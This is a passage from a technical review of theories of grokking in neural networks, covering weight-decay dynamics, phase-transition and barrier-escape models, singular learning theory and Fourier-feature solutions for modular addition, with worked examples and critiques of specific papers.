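If the labels have a size of about 1, a δ of about 1/s^L is enough to fit them. With L = 2 and α = 100, the required δ is initially about one part in 10,000, so the expansion is very accurate and the network behaves as kernel regression with its initial NTK. The required δ grows to about one part in 100 when the weights have shrunk to s = 10. At s = 1, it is about as large as θ̄, so the expansion fails and the features change. Since s = α exp(−λt), this happens at about t = (1/λ) ln α.

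Unlike in the usual lazy regime, the weights can shrink a hundredfold here, and only their direction stays nearly constant.

After the switch, training on a regression task moves the weights towards those with the smallest norm that fit every label, while training on two-class classification minimizes ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example. The classifier's margin is the smallest yᵢf(xᵢ). Larger weights can make the margin arbitrarily large, so it is meaningful only relative to the norm. The smallest weights with a margin of 1 have the largest margin relative to their norm.

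The theorem guarantees only that the weights come close to a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point, where no small change that respects the constraints reduces the norm to first order. The smallest weights that satisfy the constraints are normally a KKT point, but local minima and saddle points can be KKT points too, so training isn't guaranteed to find the smallest weights.

For any fixed c between 0 and 1, the predictions at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ approach the kernel solution as α grows and λ shrinks as a power of 1/α. At some time between (ln α)/λ and (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, the weights (or, in classification, their direction) are close to a KKT point.

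### A student with one training example

A diagonal linear network with two inputs is small enough to solve. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and the four internal weights u₁, u₂, v₁ and v₂ all start at α. The teacher has weights (1, 0), and the only training example is the input (2, 1) with label 2. Test inputs have independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, so the test loss is the squared distance between w and (1, 0).

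The data do not affect the products uᵢvᵢ, which equal s². This gives

wᵢ = 2s² sinh(qxᵢ),

with the same number q for both coordinates. Training adjusts q until the student fits the label, apart from an error of order λ. While s is large, q is tiny and sinh is almost linear, so w is proportional to the input. This is the kernel solution, (0.8, 0.4). When s is small, q has to be large, and because sinh then grows exponentially, nearly all the weight goes to the larger input coordinate. For α = 100 and λ = 0.001:

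| Time | Weight scale s | w | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,303 | 10 | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.200 |
| 4,605 | 1 | (0.80, 0.39) | 0.194 |
| 5,650 | 0.35 | (0.86, 0.28) | 0.100 |
| 6,990 | 0.09 | (0.96, 0.09) | 0.010 |

The student fits its training example almost immediately. The formula gives a time of 4,605, when the change begins, and the student reaches a test target of 0.01 at about 6,990. Raising α to 1,000 would add 2,303 to all the times in the table but would not lengthen the drop, as in the diagonal networks of Nishiyama and Imaizumi.

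The same training example can also come from the teacher (0.8, 0.4), because 2 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 2. Training would then be identical, but the test loss would be zero throughout the plateau and rise to 0.2 after the switch.

### Experiments, including one that gets worse

Lyu and colleagues call this reversal "misgrokking" and produced it in a diagonal network. They trained the network on 32 examples from two classes separated by a wide gap, which suits the early solution. Test accuracy reached 100% and much later fell to nearly 50%.

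Their example of ordinary grokking has 100,000 inputs of ±1, only three of which affect the label, and 256 training examples. The early solution has the largest margin relative to the Euclidean norm of w. The late one should have the largest margin relative to the sum of absolute weights (the L1 norm), which favours sparse solutions. When k of d inputs affect the label, standard bounds guarantee good predictions from about kd samples for the early solution and k² ln d for the late one, or 300,000 and about 100 here, ignoring constants. As predicted, the network generalized only after it switched from the early solution to the late one. But the bounds give sufficient sample sizes, so they don't prove that 256 examples are too few for the early solution.

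This experiment also shows that ln α correctly describes how the wait grows with α but doesn't give how long the wait is, because the starting point depends on the task. The initial norm was 128, so if all 200,000 weights started equal, as the theory assumes, each was only about 0.29, which has a negative logarithm. The weights were still large compared with what the fit required, because the early solution spreads over so many coordinates.

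In matrix completion, the network fills in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. With α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, it fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million steps. The formula gives 230,000 steps for this drop.

Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the addition table as training data. The network fitted the training data within a million steps and generalized after about ten million, or about 2/(ηλ). Larger initial weights and weaker weight decay lengthened the delay, while too much weight decay made training accuracy collapse. Lyu and colleagues dispute *Omnigrok*'s explanation of grokking by weight norms. They argue that doubling the weights of a homogeneous classifier never changes its predicted classes, so the norm alone cannot determine whether it generalizes.

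In classification, a network can eventually generalize even at λ = 0, because the margin still grows without weight decay, though extremely slowly. In the modular addition network, test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% as the training time went from 10^100 to 10^10,000. Lyu and colleagues reached these times by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. Such slow margin growth is therefore unlikely to explain the division run of Power and colleagues, which generalized without weight decay within a million steps.

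### Sliding along the zero-loss set

Training can have two phases even without large initial weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) keeps the initial weights fixed and lets only λ go to zero. Over any fixed length of time, training then follows the path it would take without weight decay, which leads to zero training loss. In a network with more weights than it needs, the weight settings with zero training loss usually form a continuous surface. On the much longer timescale 1/λ, the weights move along this surface in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. Musat proposed the same account of training after memorization.

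The smallest example has two weights and the training loss ½(uv − 1)², which is zero on the curve uv = 1. The contributions of the data to u² − v² cancel, which leaves

d(u² − v²)/dt = −2λ(u² − v²).

For example, suppose u starts at 4 and v at 0, with λ = 0.001. During the fast phase, u² − v² stays close to 16, so the phase ends at about (4.01, 0.25), where the curve meets u² − v² = 16. The squared error falls below 0.01 by about time 0.14. Then u² − v² shrinks as 16 exp(−2λt), and the weights move along the curve towards (1, 1), its nearest point to the origin. Their squared norm falls from 16.1 to 2.8 by time 1,040 and comes within 1% of its final value, 2, at about time 2,020. If u starts at A instead of 4, u² − v² falls to 1 at time (1/λ) ln A, which is again the law of Lyu and colleagues.

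The slow phase doesn't have to improve predictions. A network that outputs uvx makes the same predictions everywhere on the curve, so its test loss doesn't change during this phase. Suppose instead that the network's output on some new input is u, which falls from about 4 to about 1. The squared error then falls from about 9 to almost zero if the correct answer is 1, but rises from almost zero to about 9 if the correct answer is 4. Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is only about optimization and does not imply a lower test loss.

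The theorem requires smoothness, but the network need not be homogeneous. Training without weight decay must also converge to a finite point, which excludes classifiers that separate their data perfectly, since their weights grow without bound. Near that point, the zero-loss set must be a smooth surface of local minima, with the loss rising away from it with at least some minimum steepness. The slow phase then leads to KKT points of the problem of minimizing the weight norm on that surface.

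In one experiment, the network had to recover a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries, with λ = 0.001. It fitted these entries by about time 1, but the matrix it produced had many large singular values. All but three of them began to shrink around time 100, and by about 10,000 the network had recovered the target matrix. The theorem covers only part of this process, because its surface is smooth only away from degenerate points. The drift moves toward low-rank matrices, which are among the degenerate points the analysis excludes.

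The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/λ, but it doesn't predict the critical amount of data, which depends on whether the smallest weights that fit the training data also generalize. Boursier and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, grokking in regression requires weight decay. The polynomial task of Kumar and colleagues and the model of Gning and Dohmatob, who prove a delay without weight decay, are counterexamples.

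### Penalties other than weight decay

If the smallest weights don't generalize well, another penalty may select better ones. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) study a general penalty of strength β. When β is small, training first fits the data, then takes on the order of 1/(ηβ) more steps to reduce the penalty.

Their theorem gives a formula for this period, which they present as both sufficient and necessary, but ordinary weight decay can take far fewer steps. For an unseen weight that starts at 1 and must shrink until its square is 0.01, the formula gives 100/(ηβ) steps, but about 2.3/(ηβ) are enough. The theorem therefore gives only an upper limit on the waiting time and doesn't prove a delay.

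The experiments support the scaling. In one, a linear student was trained to recover 100 weights, five nonzero, from 30 measurements, with η = 0.1 and an L1 penalty of strength β = 0.00001. The constant pull of this penalty can move a weight by at most ηβ, or one millionth, per step, so correcting an error of 0.5 takes about 500,000 steps. The measured times were proportional to the largest error left by the early fit, divided by ηβ. With weight decay, the time grows only logarithmically with the leftover weight.

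Weight decay fails on this task, as it does for a random teacher in linear regression with γ > 1. It makes test error drop suddenly, but about 70% of the teacher's squared length lies in directions that the 30 measurements don't cover, so the error in those directions remains. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding", after the linear model of Levi and colleagues.

The phase boundary for the L1 penalty comes from a condition on the measurements. For any nonzero change in the weights that leaves the training predictions the same, the absolute values of the change must have a smaller sum over the coordinates where the teacher is nonzero than over the others, by some fixed factor. Any such change from the teacher then raises the L1 norm, so the teacher is the zero-loss solution with the smallest norm. With too few measurements, some change violates the condition, and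 recovery can fail however long training lasts. A similar condition applies to low-rank matrices with a penalty on the sum of singular values.

Both penalties also produced grokking in a network trained on addition modulo 97. In that network, the Euclidean norm could rise during generalization, as in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues.

### The endpoint without the dynamics

Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, leave out training time altogether and calculate how good the smallest solution is. For an L1 penalty, noiseless labels and Gaussian inputs, the critical number of samples per input dimension is

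1/γ = min over a of [ρ(1 + a²) + (1 − ρ) E(|G| − a)₊²],

where ρ is the fraction of nonzero teacher weights, G is a standard Gaussian number and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. For ρ = 0.05, the minimum is about 0.20, so a student with 100 weights needs about 20 samples. Notsawo and colleagues used 30. With weight decay on the weights themselves, the student would need 100.

At this critical ratio, if few of the teacher's nonzero weights are close to zero, the test error falls infinitely faster than the training error as the solution approaches an exact fit. A tiny drop in training error can then come with a large drop in test error. The drop in test error is larger for sparser teachers and for penalties closer to L1. With noisy labels, however, the exact L1 fit has a higher test error than an approximate one.

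Kur and colleagues also construct an extreme case with many more dimensions than samples, in which a parameter κ adjusts the shape of the norm. In the large-system limit, the solution fits the training data exactly on both sides of κ = 1, but it recovers the teacher only when κ is below 1. When κ is above 1, it predicts as badly as always outputting zero.

These results compare solutions at different penalty strengths or norms, not at different times in one training run, so they give the size of the improvement but not the length of the delay. In simulated diagonal networks, stopping training early gave nearly the same errors as choosing a stronger penalty, which suggests that the comparison also applies to different times in one run. Kur and colleagues leave a quantitative account of this connection to future work.

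### The missing half of the proof

Xu and colleagues object that neither Lyu's theorem nor Boursier's shows in general that the early solution predicts badly or that the late one predicts well. The student with one training example illustrates the second problem. The weights w = (0, 2), with u₂ = √2 and the other internal weights zero, fit the label and are a KKT point, but their test loss is 5. The exact solution shows that training doesn't end at these weights, but the general theorem cannot rule out that outcome.

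The objection is less convincing for matrix completion. Lyu and colleagues prove that the early solution fills every unknown entry with zero, except entries whose mirror image in the symmetric matrix is known. This is a bad prediction for most matrices. They also prove that training eventually recovers a low-rank matrix, up to an error that vanishes with λ, if it starts with a small random perturbation and enough well-spread known entries. All three parts of grokking therefore hold in the limit of large α. They do not prove that recovery happens near (1/λ) ln α, or give bounds for a particular finite α.

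They also restate a result by Li and co-authors on diagonal networks trained with fresh label noise, a method from Blanc and colleagues. As the learning rate η goes to zero, the early solution has a large test error, training stays there for far longer than 1/η steps, and the test error disappears on the timescale 1/η². This again establishes all three parts, for a sparse teacher and without weight decay.

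A similar proof for a general nonlinear network would need a lower bound on the kernel solution's test error for the given task. It would also need to show that training reaches a KKT point that generalizes, such as the one with the smallest norm, and bound the number of samples that solution needs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) addresses the late phase for approximately homogeneous networks. If the training objective and its gradient stay small for long enough, a layer-by-layer measure of prediction error decays, which supports better generalization. This condition is sufficient for late improvement, but a proof of grokking would also have to show that the network predicts badly before that improvement.

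## Grokking as a first-order phase transition

In the networks with large initial weights, weight decay moves the weights steadily towards a better solution. In a first-order phase transition, the delay would instead come from a barrier between two distinct states, and the network would stay in the worse one until a random fluctuation carried it across. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel calculate when two kinds of small network have such a pair of states. They do not calculate how long the crossing takes, though others have tried to in later papers.

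### Free energy and droplets

A litre of gas has far too many microscopic states for anyone to follow. Physicists follow an order parameter Φ instead, such as the density, and calculate how probable each of its values is. In a system of size d, this probability typically has the form

p(Φ) ∝ exp(−d·s(Φ)).

d·s(Φ) is the free energy at a given value of Φ, in units of the temperature. It is low if the states with that value have low energy or if there are very many of them. A large system spends almost all its time near the lowest minimum of s. If a second minimum is 0.05 higher, the system is about 1,800 times less likely to be there at d = 150, and is practically never there at d = 15,000.

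Unlike the second-order transition of Žunkovič and Ilievski, a first-order transition occurs when an existing second minimum becomes the lowest and Φ jumps to it.

Water vapour in a cylinder is the standard example. Pushing in the piston at constant temperature raises the pressure until vapour and liquid have equal free energy, and droplets form. If all the vapour condensed at once, the pressure would drop sharply and vapour would again have the lower free energy, so only some of it condenses. As the piston moves further in, more droplets form, but the pressure stays constant and the two free-energy minima stay equally deep. This mixed phase ends when no vapour is left.

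A network's hidden units (neurons) correspond to small portions of the water, and its remaining error acts like the pressure. A large error favors specialization in the teacher's feature. Each neuron that specializes reduces the error, which makes specialization less favorable for the rest.

### One distribution for every neuron

Rubin and colleagues train their networks by gradient descent with weight decay and add random noise at every step, a method called Langevin dynamics. The weights never come to rest. After enough time, though, the network reaches equilibrium, where the probability of each weight setting no longer changes:

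p(weights) ∝ exp(−(1/2σ²) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² − weight penalty).

Here σ² is the noise strength. Bayesian inference gives the same distribution if the labels have noise of variance σ² and the weights have a Gaussian prior.

The network's output is f(x) = Σ aⱼφ(wⱼ·x), so each neuron's best weights depend on what all the others do. With very many neurons and very small output weights, however, no single neuron matters much, and f hardly fluctuates around its average. One neuron then faces a fixed set of leftover errors rᵢ. Averaging over its output weight gives the probability of its hidden weights w as exp(−S(w)), with

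S(w) = d|w|²/(2σ_w²) − (A/2σ⁴) (Σ rᵢφ(w·xᵢ))².

If there were no training data, weight decay and noise would give each output weight a variance of A and each hidden weight a variance of σ_w²/d. The first term penalizes large hidden weights. The second favors neurons whose activity correlates with the network's remaining errors.

The neurons are independent and all follow this distribution. But the errors rᵢ depend on the neurons, so the solution must be self-consistent. The distribution of w determines a kernel, kernel regression with that kernel gives the average output, and the average output must give the same errors that were used in S. Unlike in the lazy regime, the kernel adapts to the task.

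### A teacher with a cubic part

In the first application, the inputs are d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the teacher depends on a single direction w* of length 1. With z = w*·x, the label is

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z).

In this model, ε is the coefficient of the cubic part. The linear and cubic parts are uncorrelated, and at ε = −0.3 the cubic part accounts for 35% of the variance of the labels. The student uses erf, an S-shaped activation function.

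The order parameter is Φ = w·w*, the component of a neuron's weights along the teacher's direction. Let b and c be the coefficients of the linear and cubic parts that the network has not yet learned, which start at 1 and ε. For σ_w² = ½, the value in the experiments, the free energy becomes

S(Φ) = d[Φ² − (u/π) q(b − cq)²], with q = Φ²/(1 + Φ²).

The strength of the reward depends on

u = n²A/(dσ⁴),

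which Rubin and colleagues call the effective interaction. More data or less noise raises it. So does a narrower network, because A is proportional to 1/N for N neurons.

Near Φ = 0 the expression in square brackets is approximately (1 − ub²/π)Φ². Raising u strengthens the reward, but the network also learns more of the linear part, which lowers b and keeps this coefficient positive, so zero remains a minimum. At larger |Φ| the cubic part matters: because c is negative, −cq adds to b, and a strongly aligned neuron gains disproportionately. This happens only because erf itself bends like a negative cubic term. With ε = +0.3, the two contributions would partly cancel.

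At u ≈ 30.2, b has fallen to about 0.29, and the formula has three equally deep minima, at Φ = 0 and about ±0.72. The paper puts the outer two at roughly ±1. Beyond this critical value the neurons behave like the condensing vapour, and the minima stay equally deep over a range of u. This gives three phases:

| Phase | Lowest minima | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian feature learning | Φ = 0 | all fluctuate around zero |
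| Mixed phase | zero and nonzero Φ, equally deep | some align with the teacher |
| Specialized phase | nonzero Φ | practically all align |

Some feature learning occurs even in the Gaussian phase. Just before the transition, the weights vary about six times as much along w* as they would without data, but no neuron is stably aligned with that direction.

### Two hundred networks

To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks, using 50 random datasets, for 360,000 epochs. They began with N = 700, d = 150 and n = 3,000, then repeated the experiment at other sizes, up to twice the width and twice the data. For the initial settings, the formula for u, which has no fitted parameters, reaches 30.2 at a noise strength of σ² = 0.18.

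The cubic part of the networks' average output started to grow at about that noise strength, and the change was sharper in larger networks. The experiment used only five noise strengths, from 0.10 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05, so the measurements place the transition between 0.15 and 0.20, or between about 24 and 44 in terms of u.

The distribution of Φ provides a more detailed test, since 200 networks with 700 neurons each give 140,000 values. At a noise strength above the transition, the measured free energy had a single minimum at zero. Below the transition, it had additional minima on both sides of zero. As the networks grew, the formula matched the measurements for rarer and rarer values of Φ.

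The networks started to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples. An infinitely wide network of this kind, which acts as a fixed kernel that treats all cubic functions alike, would need about half a million. Rubin and colleagues argue that the linear part, which is easy to learn, first draws neurons towards w*, where they can learn the cubic part. They have not proved that this reduction in data holds in general, because their theory depends on the amount of data only through n/σ², so reducing the noise has the same effect as adding examples.

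### Modular addition with one unknown

The other application is addition modulo a prime P, with squared activations and all P² input pairs as training data. Symmetry makes this case simpler. Shifting the inputs shifts the answer by the sum of the shifts, and multiplying both inputs by a number multiplies the answer by the same number. Because the modulus is prime, multiplication can turn any nonzero frequency into any other, so on average the network learns all frequencies equally well. Its remaining error is therefore always the target times an unknown number a, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the network learns.

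For one neuron and one frequency, let Φ now be the squared weight at that frequency, taken as equal for the two inputs. The free energy is

P(Φ − ua²Φ² + kΦ³).

Here u is the corresponding effective interaction, again proportional to 1/σ⁴. The reward is quadratic in Φ because a neuron helps only if it represents both inputs. For small Φ, the linear term therefore always outweighs the reward, and zero remains a minimum. The last term comes from an extra weight penalty that Rubin and colleagues add. They chose its form to keep the frequencies separate, and they report qualitatively similar results for a more natural penalty.

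At P = 401, the mixed phase runs from a noise strength σ² of 0.227 down to 0.175. The two minima are equally deep only at a particular value of ua², so ua² must stay constant throughout the mixed phase, as the pressure does in the cylinder. The error a must then fall in proportion to σ², by about 23% over this range. The paper's numerical solution gives a drop of about 30%, from 1 to 0.7. Rubin and colleagues regard this drop as a form of grokking, although about half of the squared error remains at the end of the mixed phase.

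### Equilibrium and training time

The main objection is that the theory does not describe a delay. It compares networks at equilibrium with different amounts of data, noise or width, whereas grokking happens in a single run with all of these fixed. The theory predicts a sudden change in the equilibrium state as σ² falls, but not when a network trained at one value of σ² will reach that state.

The theory also has no gap between training and test error. In the cubic case it replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, and in the modular case the training set is the whole table. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging "washes out the generalization phenomena associated with Grokking". Of the three claims a theory of grokking has to establish, this one can therefore address only late success, and only by describing the end state.

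They reply with an experiment on finite datasets, this time lowering the width instead of the noise. They trained 50 networks at each of three widths for seven million epochs, with 600 examples, d = 150 and a much stronger cubic part (ε = −1.2). The measured free energy had one minimum at 2,800 neurons. At 1,400 it had two more, which were more pronounced at 700. The large-data formulas do not strictly apply here, but they would put the transition at a width of about 2,500, which fits these results.

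The networks with 700 neurons also generalized late. Their test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply. Their predictions of the cubic part on new inputs kept improving after progress on the training inputs had slowed. This shows that networks with the predicted second kind of neuron can also grok. But feature learning could cause both the transition and the delay, and the experiment does not show that the delay came from having to cross a barrier.

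*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) points out that a late, sudden rise in accuracy does not imply a first-order transition. Zhang and co-authors have instead proposed that grokking is a slow, glass-like relaxation without an entropy barrier.

### How a barrier produces a delay

Imagine a ball in a hollow, with a deeper valley on the other side of a ridge. Random kicks move the ball around but rarely push it to the top. If the ridge has height ΔE and the kicks have strength T, the ball is at the top a fraction of roughly exp(−ΔE/T) of the time. The average wait before it escapes is therefore

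τ ≈ τ₀ exp(ΔE/T),

where τ₀ depends on friction and on the shape of the hollow and the ridge. Chemists call this the Arrhenius law, and Kramers derived it for a particle in a potential well. With ΔE/T = 5, the wait is about 150 times τ₀. Halving the noise makes it about 22,000 times τ₀.

The escape-rate formula does not include the depth of the valley beyond the barrier. *Overcoming Barriers* (2025), a study of systems with several phases, makes the same point. Escape is complete once the system first crosses the barrier, so the landscape beyond it should not affect the rate.

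The waiting time is also random. If the barrier is high, the chance of escaping in the next moment is constant, so the waits in identical runs follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The models with slow modes instead predict nearly the same delay for every run from the same starting weights.

In the cubic-teacher model, the barrier at the transition is low. The formula for S gives a height of about 0.01d. For d = 150, the height is 1.5, which lengthens the wait by a factor of only about 4.5. For d = 1,500, the factor would be about three million. High barriers therefore require much larger systems than those in these experiments, at least near the transition.

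### Traps in a deep linear network

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the Arrhenius law to linear networks with at least three layers. If the layers are balanced, the loss separates into one term for each feature of the data. For a feature of strength m and a network with three layers, this term is

½(s − m)² + (3λ/2)s^(2/3),

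where s is the strength with which the network has learned the feature. The penalty rises infinitely steeply at s = 0, so ignoring the feature is always a local minimum. With weak enough weight decay there is another minimum at a positive s, with a barrier between them. A state that is stable against small disturbances although a better one exists is called metastable. With only two layers the penalty is proportional to s, and there is no barrier.

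The noise comes from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The noise has an effective temperature proportional to η/B, where B is the batch size. The Arrhenius law then predicts that ln τ grows linearly with B/η.

The main experiments used two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8, and weight decay of λ = 0.32. From random initial weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs. To produce a delay, Ersoy and Wiesner first trained the network with stronger weight decay until it lost one feature, then lowered λ to 0.32. The network then took about 5,500 epochs to recover the lost feature. When it had lost both features, it recovered them one at a time, which took more than 10,000 epochs.

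They then measured the escape time at five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, averaging over 50 runs at each. A straight line fitted ln τ against B/η with R² = 0.991. This is weaker support than the R² suggests, because a waiting time merely proportional to 1/η, as in the models with slow modes, would give R² = 0.91 at the same learning rates. The batch size was 64 throughout, so the experiment did not test the predicted dependence on B.

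The barrier heights also disagree. The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, while the paper calculates 0.003 from the loss. It attributes the difference to the many other directions in weight space, but correcting for them adds a constant to ln τ and cannot change the slope. The paper's own equations give a barrier of about 0.028, not 0.003, with its top at s ≈ 0.09 instead of 0.41. According to the same equations, the weaker feature's learned state has a higher penalized loss at λ = 0.32 than the state without it, so learning the feature would move the network to a worse state.

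The noise that is supposed to push the network out of the trap also nearly vanishes near s = 0. In a three-layer network, the gradient for one weight contains the weights of the other two layers as factors, and near s = 0 these are all small for the missing feature. In 2023, Wang and Jacot described one-way jumps, from more features to fewer, in deep linear networks with weight decay.

With plenty of data, training and test error fell together in these experiments. To produce a gap between them, Ersoy and Wiesner used only 25 training examples, again started the network in a trap, and set λ = 0.0025. Test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs, then both dropped at the same time, so the network had not finished fitting its training data before it generalized.

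This run probably does not involve escape over a barrier. At λ = 0.0025 the barrier is only about 10⁻⁸ high. The training set also has only 25 examples, fewer than the stated batch size of 64, so unless batches repeat examples, each contains the whole set and there is no SGD noise. Slow growth from very small weights, as in the diagonal networks with small starting weights, could produce the same plateau.

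Even if the escape mechanism worked as described, something would have to put an ordinary network into the trap, since randomly initialized networks learned both features almost immediately. Ersoy and Wiesner predict that a task with several features should produce grokking in several stages, and that deeper networks should have higher barriers and longer delays. These predictions could test the mechanism in other settings.

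### Grokking without random noise

Networks can grok without random noise during training. Kumar and colleagues trained their polynomial network with plain gradient descent, and the delay in Lyu's theorem occurs under gradient flow. Grokking therefore does not require noise to push the network over a barrier.

In *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, Acharya and Dhakal (2026) tested whether noise is sufficient for grokking by training networks with two hidden layers on modular addition. With AdamW and the full training set in every batch, which eliminates sampling noise, the networks grokked for moduli between about 29 and 59. With ordinary gradient descent plus Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions, test accuracy reached about 60–80%, higher than without the added noise, but never 100% within a million steps.

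The comparison changes two things, because AdamW also adapts the step size of every weight. The failure may therefore come from ordinary gradient descent rather than the noise. Acharya and Dhakal argue that noise must follow the shape of the loss surface to be useful, which would make a single temperature a poor description of training.

### Singular learning theory

Another line of work starts from the free energy of a whole solution instead of a single neuron. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures how many weight settings do nearly as well as a given solution. If the loss near a solution is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below δ fill a disc whose area is proportional to δ. If the loss is w₁², so that w₂ has no effect, they fill a strip whose width is proportional to δ^½, which is much larger than δ when δ is small. The exponent,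 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, is the local learning coefficient, here written Λ.

For n training examples and an average loss L at the solution, the free energy is approximately

F ≈ nL + Λ ln n.

If two solutions fit the data equally well, one whose coefficient is lower by 1 is about n times as probable. So if generalizing solutions have lower coefficients than memorizing ones, the Bayesian distribution favours them.

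*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) separates this preference from the question of when training moves from one solution to the other. It uses the theory only for the preference and studies the move empirically. In 100 runs on addition modulo 53, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy improved, although the estimate used only training data. This fits a move towards a solution with more equivalent weight settings, but it does not predict when the move happens.

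Their formulas do not confirm that the generalizing solution has the lower coefficient. For the 1,024 hidden units used in this experiment, they give a coefficient of at most about 27,000 for memorizing with fixed hidden weights and about 81,000 for a typical generalizing solution. These numbers are not directly comparable because the memorizing formula leaves out the hidden weights. Cullen and colleagues also warn that a trained network can have a lower coefficient than the typical one, and that the connection between the Bayesian distribution and SGD remains open.

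Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, hypothesizes that the time between memorizing and generalizing grows exponentially with the drop in free energy. To test this, Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the pairs as training data, and 168 of the networks (33.6%) grokked. Among those, larger drops in free energy went with longer delays, but the R² was low, so the drop explained little of the variation in delay. Lakkapragada calls the result consistent with the hypothesis.

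The comparison could not include the remaining 332 runs, including any that would have generalized after training stopped, so the sample lacks the longest delays. The printed formula also has the wrong sign, so it predicts shorter delays for larger drops.

A second test used very small networks that pass through several transitions as they learn to store more features than they have dimensions. The relationship between delay and free energy was the opposite of that in the first test, and it reversed when Lakkapragada changed the method for detecting transitions. The paper calls this test inconclusive.

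Even a strong correlation would not have confirmed an Arrhenius law. Lakkapragada measured the difference in free energy between the starting and final states, but the waiting time depends on the height of the barrier between them, which that difference does not determine. Lakkapragada leaves a method for measuring the barrier to future work.

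## Modular addition: proofs about how much data is needed

Rubin and colleagues use the whole addition table as training data, so their equilibrium theory of modular addition doesn't give a critical amount of data. Deriving one requires some idea of what the network has to learn. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) wrote down weights that solve the task, and most later proofs build on similar solutions.

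### A network that adds with waves

The network adds n and m modulo p. Each hidden unit has one weight for every possible n and one for every possible m. It adds the two that apply, squares the sum and passes the result on to every candidate answer q through an output weight. A hidden unit with frequency k has the weights

cos(2πkn/p + φ₁), cos(2πkm/p + φ₂) and cos(2πkq/p + φ₃).

Write A, B and C for the three angles. Squaring the sum of the first two cosines gives

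(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The useful term is cos(A + B), which equals cos(2πk(n + m)/p) apart from the phase φ₁ + φ₂. It depends only on n + m modulo p, because adding p to n + m adds k full turns to the angle.

Multiplying cos(A + B) by the output weight gives ½ cos(A + B − C) + ½ cos(A + B + C). Gromov sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, so that the phases cancel in A + B − C and leave

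½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p).

All the other terms still contain some combination of φ₁ and φ₂. If many units share a frequency but have random phases, the useful terms add up and the others nearly cancel.

A few well-chosen phases can make the cancellation exact. Take four units with (φ₁, φ₂) equal to (0, 0), (0, π), (π/2, −π/2) and (π/2, π/2). The second and fourth have φ₃ = π, which reverses the sign of their output weights. With A and B now written without their phases, the four units together give

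(cos A + cos B)² − (cos A − cos B)² + (sin A − sin B)² − (sin A + sin B)² = 4 cos(A + B).

Four more units, with φ₁ and φ₂ each raised by π/4, also remove the cos(A + B + C) term, so eight units per frequency are enough.

Summing over the frequencies picks out the answer. For 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5, the cosines are:

| Candidate q | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
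| 1 or 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −1 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −1 |

For any p, the sum is p − 1 at the correct answer and −1 everywhere else. A single frequency would be enough to rank the correct answer first, but at p = 97 the correct answer would lead its neighbours by only 0.002, compared with 97 when all the frequencies are summed. Frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine, so an exact network needs only (p − 1)/2 frequencies and 4(p − 1) hidden units.

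Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay, and their weights became periodic as they did. In the trained networks, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with gradient descent. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) dispute that gradient descent finds this particular solution, and report that it did not seem to in their experience.

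The same weights work for any task of the form f₁(n) + f₂(m) modulo p. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later gave one. Gromov's networks failed on n³ + nm² + m, as did the earlier transformers of Power and colleagues.

The formula describes a finished network, so it doesn't include the training set or the training time. Gromov measured a critical fraction of the table, which fell as p grew, and expected that someone could calculate it. Even measuring it is hard, because training takes extremely long near that fraction.

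### Why a fixed kernel needs much of the table

Mohamadi and colleagues study the same kind of network, with squared activations, on two versions of the task. In the regression version, each of the p³ possible examples is a triple (a, b, c), labeled p if a + b equals c modulo p and 0 otherwise. In the classification version, the network is given one of p² possible pairs (a, b) and has to choose the value of a + b modulo p.

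The lower bound comes from symmetry. A network with random initial weights treats the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so relabelling them throughout the training set only relabels the predictions in the same way. This property is called permutation equivariance. A kernel method that has it must do equally well, on average, on every table made by separately permuting the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers.

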